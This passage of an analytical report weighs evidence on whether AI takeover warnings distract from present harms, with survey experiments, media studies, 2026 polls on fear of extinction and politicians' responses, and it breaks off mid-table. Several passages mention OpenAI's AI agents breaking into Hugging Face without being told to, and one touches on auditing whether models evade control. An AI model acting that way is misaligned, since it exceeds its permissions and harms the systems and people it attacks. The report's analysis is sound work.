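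The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some effects will appear by chance, so the p-values in brackets are adjusted to account for this. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What people rated | Scale | February (US) | May (US and UK) | June (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
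| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
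| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The existential headlines made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. In February, contrary to the distraction claim, they also made people more inclined to think it could cause immediate harm. Only one result fits the claim. In May, people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in June considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

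These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants read only five short items. The control group also read nothing about AI, so we can't learn from comparisons with it what people miss when an editor prints a story about extinction instead of one about bias.

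The rating questions also allowed participants to give both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but in their article they test the distraction claim with the ratings.

### Takeover in the news

If newspapers seldom print takeover stories, those stories can't displace much coverage of present harms. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They used software to find groups of words with related meanings, then labelled each group. Existential risk was one of dozens of themes. Others included bias, misinformation, job losses, surgery and robot vacuum cleaners.

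Bias is a theme for both the newspapers and the Twitter posts in the published selection. The theme labelled "existential risk" comes from Twitter, where its closest words include "take over" and "wipe out". The nearest equivalent in the newspapers combines "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons", which are a different worry because people control them.

Judging by these themes, the press doesn't seem obsessed with takeover. But the list doesn't show how many stories dealt with each theme or which stories reached the front page. The search terms included "chatbot" and "big data", so the collection contains a great many articles about ordinary products, which would make any kind of harm look rare. The collection also ends two years before the break-in at Hugging Face.

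Other research suggests that fear of losing control has become more prominent. Anthis and colleagues cite a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing concern about loss of control as well as hopes for AI in health care. Hoes and Gilardi, citing a study of British headlines, write that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. In UW Newsroom's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists blame both the industry leaders who make such predictions and the reporters who invite them.

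Journalists may find AI takeover easier to write about than present harms. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books like Nick Bostrom's contain wonderful stories, which make the subject easy to discuss but don't make it the greatest risk. A biased credit score is harder to turn into a story, and the person it harms may never find out.

None of these studies tested whether takeover stories replace stories about present harms. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles about AI's dangers in one year, all on present harms. The next year it prints 300, with 200 on present harms and 100 on takeover. The share of articles about present harms has fallen to two-thirds, but their number has doubled. Critics of takeover warnings could accurately cite the drop in share, and defenders the rise in number.

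Anthis and colleagues argue that warnings could also do harm because people simplify what they hear. "Superintelligence is coming, and we need strict regulation" can reach investors as "superintelligence is coming". Their example is Sam Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of stopping AI, was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This supports Nature's complaint that doomsday talk encourages a race, though Anthis and colleagues did not measure how often warnings have this effect.

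### Laws and budgets

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument "largely unsupported". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic harm. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The paper also cites a 2023 analysis which found that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding and that Google searches on their subjects had held steady or grown.

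One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but readers can check the argument. The argument's main weakness is that its examples show only that politicians gave present harms some attention. They might have given them more if nobody had warned of takeover. The examples also date from 2023 and 2024, when the warnings were less prominent than in 2026.

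Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are much more worried, and argue that speculation about existential risk gets in the way of regulating the harm AI does now. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found that few considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. Their review is useful evidence of what existential risk researchers overlook, but it can't show that anyone else overlooks corporate power, because they selected papers mainly about existential risk. They also say that Marc Andreessen helped bring the existential risk agenda into American policymaking, although he is one of its best-known opponents.

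Kayser-Bril bases his case on events in Brussels. In 2021, he writes, the European Commission listed proven risks of AI and did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction from the one-sentence statement. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

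That sequence could mean the distraction worked, but von der Leyen may have had other reasons, such as fear of burdening European companies. OpenAI had also lobbied to soften the Act in 2022, before the extinction statement. The Act that passed in 2024 still covers AI in hiring, credit and policing.

The House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not divert policymakers from immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article itself argues that debates in wealthy countries, even those about immediate harms, poorly describe what AI could do to poorer countries. It gives the example of Kenya, which had misinformation wars before modern chatbots existed. If the article is right, a government could ignore every takeover warning and still neglect many of the people AI harms.

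Staffing records would be better evidence than speeches of whether takeover warnings draw resources away from present harms. Suppose a regulator has 100 people working on discrimination and fraud, and it announces a new AI safety team of 20 to test powerful models. The press release could look the same whether the government paid for 20 more people or the regulator moved 20 of its 100, but the move would leave a fifth fewer people working on discrimination and fraud.

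Whether private funding for takeover research takes money from work on AI's present harms depends on what the donor would otherwise have funded. It does if a foundation drops a civil rights group to pay for the research, but not if the foundation would otherwise have bought mosquito nets. Comparing the two fields' total budgets can't settle this.

Researchers could count the hearings and bills on takeover and on present harms, then find out why the bills on present harms failed. Some may have run out of time because legislators were busy with takeover, while others may have failed because companies opposed them. Enforcement matters more to the people AI harms, since a law against discrimination helps little if nobody enforces it. Researchers could compare how many discrimination, fraud and privacy cases regulators opened before and after 2023, in countries where takeover warnings were prominent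 and in countries where they weren't.

A study of this question would also need a way to classify work that deals with both present harms and existential risk. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 sets of guidelines, had separate categories for documents about short-term problems, long-term problems and both. Without the third category, a study would count every mention of existential risk as attention taken from present harms, and so would assume the claim it was meant to test.

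### Who gains from neglect?

AI companies have an obvious interest in keeping attention away from present harms, because people can sue them over those harms today. Bristow and colleagues say that a company can use talk of extinction to appear to welcome regulation while avoiding legal questions about copyright and surveillance. The company doesn't have to intend this, and academics who warn of takeover may help the company by accident.

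There is little evidence that companies in general behave this way. In Saeri and colleagues' study, listed companies that develop general-purpose AI were far more likely to acknowledge discrimination than misalignment. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since it could lead them to regulate more. The size of that risk depends on which rules politicians choose. A law that applied only once a model reached some future level of ability would place no burden on companies today. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such a law could be a distraction, but they saw no sign that politicians were taking this approach.

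The distraction claim can also serve a company's interests. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions about its future abilities. Meta had many current problems of its own, so he was hardly diverting attention from them, but his argument was also convenient for a company that was training large models and didn't want a pause.

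### Can the same rules deal with both?

If the same rules helped with both takeover and present harms, attention to one would do less harm to work on the other. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Bristow and colleagues find that both camps distrust technology companies' promises, want stronger regulation and support many of the same proposals. If a law gives outside auditors access to a model, one team can look for discrimination and another for deception. If companies have to pay for the damage their products do, they have a reason to look for both.

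In practice, the two kinds of audit might have little in common. An auditor needs to know whom an employer rejected to find out whether its hiring software discriminates, but has to test a model itself, preferably before anyone uses it, to find out whether it would evade control. Swoboda and colleagues give another example of how remedies can differ. Someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudiced material from the training data, but this might do nothing to stop a more advanced system from pursuing its own goals.

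The two concerns can also call for rules that cover different companies. SB 1047 would have covered only very expensive models, which is sensible if the fear is a takeover by the most capable systems. But a cheap program can discriminate against job applicants as much as an expensive one can. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed the bill, saying that smaller, specialised models could be equally or more disruptive.

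Liability works better for present harms than for a takeover, because someone has to be left to sue. It could still reduce the risk of a takeover by making companies pay for smaller failures, such as break-ins by their AI agents. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from taking a small risk of a disaster that would destroy everything, including the company and the courts.

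Gebru and her colleagues' deeper objection is about who makes the decisions. They reject the idea that society's "only choice is how fast to run", and want the people AI affects, such as migrants, artists and gig workers, to have a say in what companies build. Audits could make a company's models safer without giving those people any say. According to Bristow and colleagues, some critics reject cooperation with takeover researchers altogether. Others would accept it if the researchers first admitted that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.

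## What does the public think of the warnings and of those who make them?

In polls in the autumn of 2026, most Americans said AI might endanger humanity, and most also said they had little trust in the people who run AI companies. Far fewer thought extinction was likely, and in a poll that spring only a small minority ranked AI among their top political issues. Estimates of public fear that year ranged from 27 to 73 per cent, mostly because pollsters worded their questions differently.

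### What the pollsters asked

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The lowest comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), which reports a poll by the online magazine The Argument in which 27 per cent of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

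A Politico poll fell in between, with 63 per cent of adults seeing at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Public First, the London research company that carried out the poll, is not affiliated with Public First Action, the political group that Anthropic funds (GZERO Media, 2026). In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 per cent of adults saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

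Other pollsters asked how AI might behave or how fast companies should develop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development, not stop it. The Reuters/Ipsos results in the table come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. AP-NORC is a survey centre that works with the Associated Press. Its results come from Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and the dates come from Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026).

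| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What it asked | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Express Tribune |
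| CBS News | Published 18 September | Adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do | CBS News |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad | The Straits Times |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
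| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Fortune |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, with about half answering some questions | How high is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | 33% high | The Pulse of NH |

The wording of the questions in the table comes from the news reports and may differ slightly from the pollsters' own. Only the CBS News question mentions AI acting on its own. Someone who expects terrorists to kill everyone with an AI-designed virus could answer yes to all the questions about extinction or survival, although such an attack would be misuse of AI and not a takeover.

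### How 73, 63 and 27 per cent can all be right

A voter who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would probably tell Quinnipiac that she was concerned, which would put her among its 73 per cent. She might tell Politico that the risk was moderate or significant, which would put her among its 63 per cent. But she would tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely, so she would not be counted in its 27 per cent.

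Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to agree with, because it asks whether future systems "could potentially threaten" survival, and people can worry about a mere possibility. Politico's depends heavily on the word "moderate", which has no agreed meaning and sits in the middle of the scale, where unsure people often end up. Only 37 per cent of Americans saw a serious risk, so Politico has a majority only if it includes the "moderate" answers. The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, therefore goes well beyond what the poll found. Landymore also reports that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15 per cent who presumably didn't know.

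The polls agree more closely if we count only the strongest answers. Quinnipiac found 38 per cent very concerned, 37 per cent told Politico that destruction was almost certain or a significant risk, 33 per cent saw a high risk in the ABC poll, and 27 per cent told The Argument that extinction was likely. The gap between the highest and lowest figures shrinks from 46 points to 11. Timing may explain part of the remaining gap, since The Argument's poll took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also covered only registered voters, while the others covered all adults.

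Roughly a third of Americans say they take the danger very seriously, and another quarter to a third are somewhat worried. The margin of error that pollsters publish, 2.2 points in Politico's case, covers only chance differences in who took part, not the effect of question wording, which can be many times larger.

The figure is much lower when people have to choose among dangers. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* describes a survey that asked people to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9 to 16 per cent included robots or AI, while 53 to 65 per cent included nuclear war. Someone who saw a moderate risk from AI could still have left it out because three other dangers seemed more likely.

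### Worry without urgency

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which is different from whether it worries them. Only 6 per cent of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues. Of all voters, 27 per cent expected AI to end humanity, and Jain reports that exactly 25 per cent thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as an important issue. That leaves only about 2 per cent who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or about 7 per cent of those who expected it. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority, though rounding makes the calculation rough.

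Another Public First survey, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, is more encouraging for campaigners. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media. But the question covered a longer period than an election, and people who chose "AI development" could have been thinking of lost jobs as easily as extinction.

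Extinction also ranks low when people compare the dangers of AI with one another. The Seismic Foundation found that it came last among the public's concerns about AI. The foundation advocates AI safety and would hardly have wanted this result, which makes it more believable. In the October ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs and 54 per cent that it would increase inequality, against 33 per cent for extinction. Respondents could call all of these risks high, so a limit on their choices doesn't explain the lower figure for extinction.

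Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The opposition to data centres fits this explanation, since people can see a data centre and hear its fans. In the ABC poll, 72 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a new one in their own community. Feeling powerless may also play a part. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, but said he didn't have "anything I can do to control it" (Fortune carries the interview).

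Some respondents may have ticked "likely" without really expecting extinction, because a pollster asked about something they had never thought through. One sign of such weakly held opinions is that answers change a lot with the choices offered, as they do when pollsters ask whether AI is good or bad. The first row of the next table comes from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Poll | Harmful | Beneficial | Neither, both or no opinion |
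|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026: does AI do more harm or more good? | 39% | 9% | 52% said equal amounts |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September: is AI's impact on society negative or positive? | 39% | 11% | About 50% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September: will AI do more harm or good in your daily life? | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October: is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | 42% | About 1% |

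The share of people with a favourable view of AI ranges from 9 to 42 per cent across polls, and public opinion cannot have swung that far in a few months. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and more than half of them did. When a pollster offers no middle answer, many people who would have chosen it pick a side, and a newspaper can then report that a majority of Americans think AI is bad.

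Opinions about what to do are also unsettled, especially among people who take less part in politics. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 22 per cent of Politico's American sample didn't know whether AI development should pause. The figure was 16 per cent among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 13 per cent among those who voted for Kamala Harris, so it must have been much higher among people who voted for neither.

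Weakly held opinions can harden quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little hint of how badly the Republicans would suffer in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The break-in at Hugging Face happened after The Argument's poll, so AI may well have become more salient since, although 6 per cent is a very low starting point.

### Machines, or the people who use them?

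More Americans fear what people will do with AI than what AI will do by itself. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Another 2 per cent volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12 per cent gave no opinion. Many of the 73 per cent who were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking mainly of misuse. But people who feared both had to choose one, so more than 33 per cent may worry about agents.

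People answering polls don't always have to distinguish between humans misusing AI and AI acting on its own. The 73 per cent who see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems could be thinking of criminals with a chatbot or of OpenAI's agents, which nobody had told to attack Hugging Face. In the same poll, 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This resembles the slow erosion of human control through over-reliance, which Bengio and colleagues treat as related to loss of control. Nearly twice as many Americans see a high risk of this dependence as see a high risk of extinction.

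About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is limited evidence of concern, because about as many said the same of protecting workers and respondents did not have to choose between the two. Questions that pose a trade-off are better evidence. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent thought the opposite.

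### Slower, but not stopped

Support for a pause depends on which other options pollsters offer. Politico asked Americans whether AI was already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because of the benefits. They preferred the pause by 48 per cent to 31. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four positions, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Some of Politico's 48 per cent would probably have chosen a slowdown if Politico had offered one.

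A survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found the highest support for a pause, at just under two-thirds of American adults. It asked about a pause "until safety is proven", which mentions the benefit of stopping but not what people would give up. The survey came about nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so if events alone had driven support, Politico's figure should have been the higher of the two. The wording is therefore the likelier explanation for the difference. Nearly three-quarters of respondents favoured slow, heavily regulated development, which is consistent with the other polls showing that Americans prefer caution to a complete stop.

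### Believing people they don't trust

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Three per cent trusted them a lot. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, three-quarters of Americans said they worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys on both sides of the Atlantic in which people distrusted both AI and the executives who promote it. An article on the French digital newsstand Youboox reports that 81 per cent of the people surveyed distrusted Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, and about 75 per cent distrusted Dario Amodei and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai.

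Amodei's score fits poorly with the theory that companies warn of takeover to look trustworthy. He has warned about AI far more than Pichai has, yet about as many people distrust him. Many respondents probably knew little about either man and were judging technology executives in general. The warnings don't seem to have won over the public, though they could still have impressed business customers, who follow them more closely.

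People who distrust an executive may still think he believes his own warnings, and Politico asked about that too. The Express Tribune reports that about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26 per cent thought the leaders were marketing their products, a view popular with commentators. Public First asked the same question in five other countries, and respondents in all of them also leaned towards thinking the leaders were sincere, according to the Romanian news channel Digi24. Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to suspect marketing.

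The Express Tribune's account of the question refers to AI leaders, but Digi24's refers to the staff of AI laboratories, who have more to lose by speaking out and less to gain. Respondents might reasonably believe an engineer who resigned and still doubt the engineer's boss. Either way, the public has no inside knowledge of anyone's motives, so the result is evidence of how people received the warnings, not of whether the warnings were sincere.

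Many people must both believe in the danger and distrust AI leaders. If 73 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about human survival and 74 per cent had little or no trust in these leaders, at least 47 per cent were in both groups, because the two figures add up to 147 per cent.

People can consistently distrust AI companies and believe their warnings. Someone who distrusts a chemical company can still believe it when it reports a leak at its own plant, since companies rarely invent bad news about themselves. Distrust can also make the warning more alarming, because a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of people who seem careless or greedy. A respondent can believe that Amodei is sincere about the risk without trusting him to control it, and so want someone else in charge.

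The survey for the Future of Life Institute found that people who wanted guidance on AI safety trusted university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, but one in five adults trusted nobody. This result calls for caution because the Institute works with or resembles most of the trusted groups. On the question of who should determine how advanced AI develops, technology companies still came fourth, behind scientific organisations and government regulators.

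The public trusts political parties on AI no more than it trusts the companies. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, while 39 per cent trusted neither, according to Pointer. In the ABC poll, about half trusted neither party, although two-thirds thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

### Do warnings change minds?

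September 2026 was a nearly ideal test of whether the warnings change public opinion, because they were suddenly widespread. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The same pollsters had asked since March whether AI was having a negative impact on society. The share who said yes rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest figure yet, but chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points if the August sample was about as large as September's.

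Quinnipiac University Poll also repeated a question and found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had changed little since March. Answers to the two repeated questions give no sign that the warnings and the July break-in transformed opinion. But both questions were about AI in general, so people could have become more afraid of takeover without changing their answers.

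Attitudes to AI had already worsened before September. In their yearly survey, Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, though it had been 40 per cent in 2023. The recent rise was fastest among young adults. Over the same year, the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent.

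Fear for humanity's future was widespread in 2023 as well. In May that year, 61 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity, 22 per cent disagreed and 17 per cent were unsure, according to Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. Politico's results in September 2026 were almost the same, with 63 per cent seeing at least a moderate risk, 22 per cent seeing little or none and about 15 per cent in neither group. The questions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but there is no sign that three years of warnings greatly increased the share of people who were worried. But the earlier poll was taken less than two months after the pause letter, so it doesn't show what people thought before the warnings became news.

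A study of an event at Harvard University found that the audience's median estimate of the danger rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This is a much larger effect than in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, where a few headlines moved opinion only slightly. But the Harvard audience had chosen to come and may have been unusually open to persuasion. Unlike the experiments, the study also had no control group of similar people who stayed away or heard a different talk. Some of the rise could reflect the mood in the room or a wish to give the answer the speakers hoped for, and it might have faded within a week.

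News events may persuade people more than the warnings do, but polls can't easily separate their effects. OpenAI's admission, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came within eight weeks. A pollster would have needed to ask the same question about takeover in June, August and October to tell which of them changed people's minds.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank that favours new technology, sees a classic technology panic, in which people fear what AI will do although it has had few bad effects so far. He pointed out to Politico that in five of the six countries it surveyed, at least a third of people rarely or never used AI. In his view, they had heard frightening stories without feeling the benefits, and he expects their fear to ease as they gain experience with AI.

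So far, experience with AI has not had that effect in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that the share of Americans who had never used AI tools had fallen from 33 to 27 per cent in a year, while trust in the information AI produces was largely unchanged. Young adults have taken up AI readily, but Gallup found that the share of them who think it does more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026. Worry about jobs rather than takeover may explain the change, since the share who expect AI to reduce employment rose by 13 points in a year. Chilson may still be right about fear of extinction in particular, a fear that using a chatbot can neither confirm nor refute.

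### Other countries

Politico's poll covered more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22 to 33 per cent saw a very low risk or none, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. Answers were therefore similar across the six countries, although most of the companies that issue the warnings are American.

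In the United States, 17 per cent of people thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12 per cent across all six countries, which implies about 11 per cent in the other five. Views also differed more by party in the United States than in Europe or Canada. Harris voters backed a pause by 58 per cent to 28, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44 per cent to 40. Nearly half of Trump voters thought their country should not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In Britain and Canada, 53 per cent would accept falling behind for the sake of safety, Digi24 reports.

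British opinion of AI is often closer to American opinion than to that of Britain's neighbours. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons said AI already harms society, but only 35 per cent of people in continental Europe did. When asked about AI's merits, between 41 and 45 per cent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral answers or said they didn't know. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 41 per cent of Britons are afraid of AI, though 43 per cent expect to use it in future.

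The warnings usually appear in English first, which might explain some of this pattern, but none of these surveys tested that. And the continental figures are about harm AI already does, which many people who warn of takeover hardly mention.

There is much less evidence from Asia, Africa and Latin America. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) seems to point the other way. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports that no more than 30 per cent of adults in any of Pew's 25 countries were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and that Brazil was among the most concerned, along with the United States, Italy and Australia. The two results are compatible, because a person can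 feel hopeful about AI overall and still be more concerned than excited about its spread.

Public First's 15-country survey, in which just over a third of respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns, included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. AI is therefore a worry well beyond rich countries. But none of these three global results is about takeover, so they can't show whether people in Lagos or Jakarta share the fear that Public First found in London and Paris.

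In some of these countries, people's answers about whether AI will destroy humanity might mostly reflect how the pollster described it, because few people there have heard a lot about AI yet. When Pew asked, about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about it, but in some poorer countries the figure was as low as 12 per cent.

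## How have politicians, business leaders and other institutions responded?

American politicians disagree about takeover warnings, but not along party lines. President Donald Trump calls an AI takeover a hoax and refuses to slow development. In September 2026, his former chief strategist, Steve Bannon, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders headlined an event held to call for a tougher response to AI. Most churches, unions and foreign governments have connected the warnings to concerns they already had, such as work, war or dependence on other countries' technology.

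### "I am the Hoax Buster"

Trump responded within two days to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. On 13 September he called demands for regulation "treasonous" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that he published six posts on the subject the next day. One dismissed the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", according to RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026). He compared this idea to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects.

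Trump's reasons were economic growth and China. He expects AI and data centres to become the greatest engine of economic development in history, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. The Indian Express' *A sick conspiracy* (2026) reports that he also said only people in China were happy about the calls for rules. These arguments concern the downsides of caution and provide no evidence about whether AI systems will stay under control.

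Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His former adviser David Sacks opposes the same proposals but thinks they would benefit at least one company. He accuses Anthropic of wanting rules because they would protect it from competitors.

Trump has called the danger a hoax and himself the guardrail, two claims that fit together awkwardly because a guardrail is only useful if there is a danger. He also claimed that his government had already stopped Anthropic from doing anything harmful. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, interpreted the hoax remark more narrowly, telling reporters that it referred to the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. That position is easier to defend, but few of the people who warn of takeover make such a claim. Evan Hubinger puts the chance at more than 10 per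 cent, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent covers a few decades.

The Trump administration has taken some precautions. In June Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release, and in September he announced an AI Force and an AI "czar", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But he has ruled out compulsory licensing. He also has money at stake. His 2026 financial disclosures show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies with AI projects, The New Republic reports.

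### Different reasons for the same limits

Sanders gave loss of control as his reason for a ban on superintelligence. In an interview, he asked whether people really wanted to build something that "could act independently of human control" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). At the Pro-Human Assembly, the event with Bannon, he talked more about who makes the decisions, saying that a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all of them in pursuit of more wealth and power (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*).

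Six months earlier, Sanders had put more emphasis on work. In March he proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which he said should last "until we protect working people", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The conditions for lifting it included rules on job losses and the use of union labour to build data centres. The first finding in the draft text, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), also already cited warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders.

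Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, shares several of these concerns. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced AI, partly to find out how likely humans were to lose control of it. Two months later he and another Democrat, Mark Warner, proposed making companies report the jobs they cut because of AI. Hawley has campaigned against the power of large technology companies for years and wants to cut American ties with Chinese AI.

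Bannon signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The same year, he warned that AI would destroy the entry-level jobs that people in their twenties depend on, and accused technology billionaires of wanting a new feudalism.

| Politician | Position | Takeover | Jobs | Corporate power | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | No slowdown | Calls it a hoax | Expects an economic boom | Not a stated concern | A main reason to keep going |
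| Mike Johnson | Wary of too many rules | Denies that everyone will soon be dead | Not a stated concern | Not a stated concern | Fears losing America's lead over other countries |
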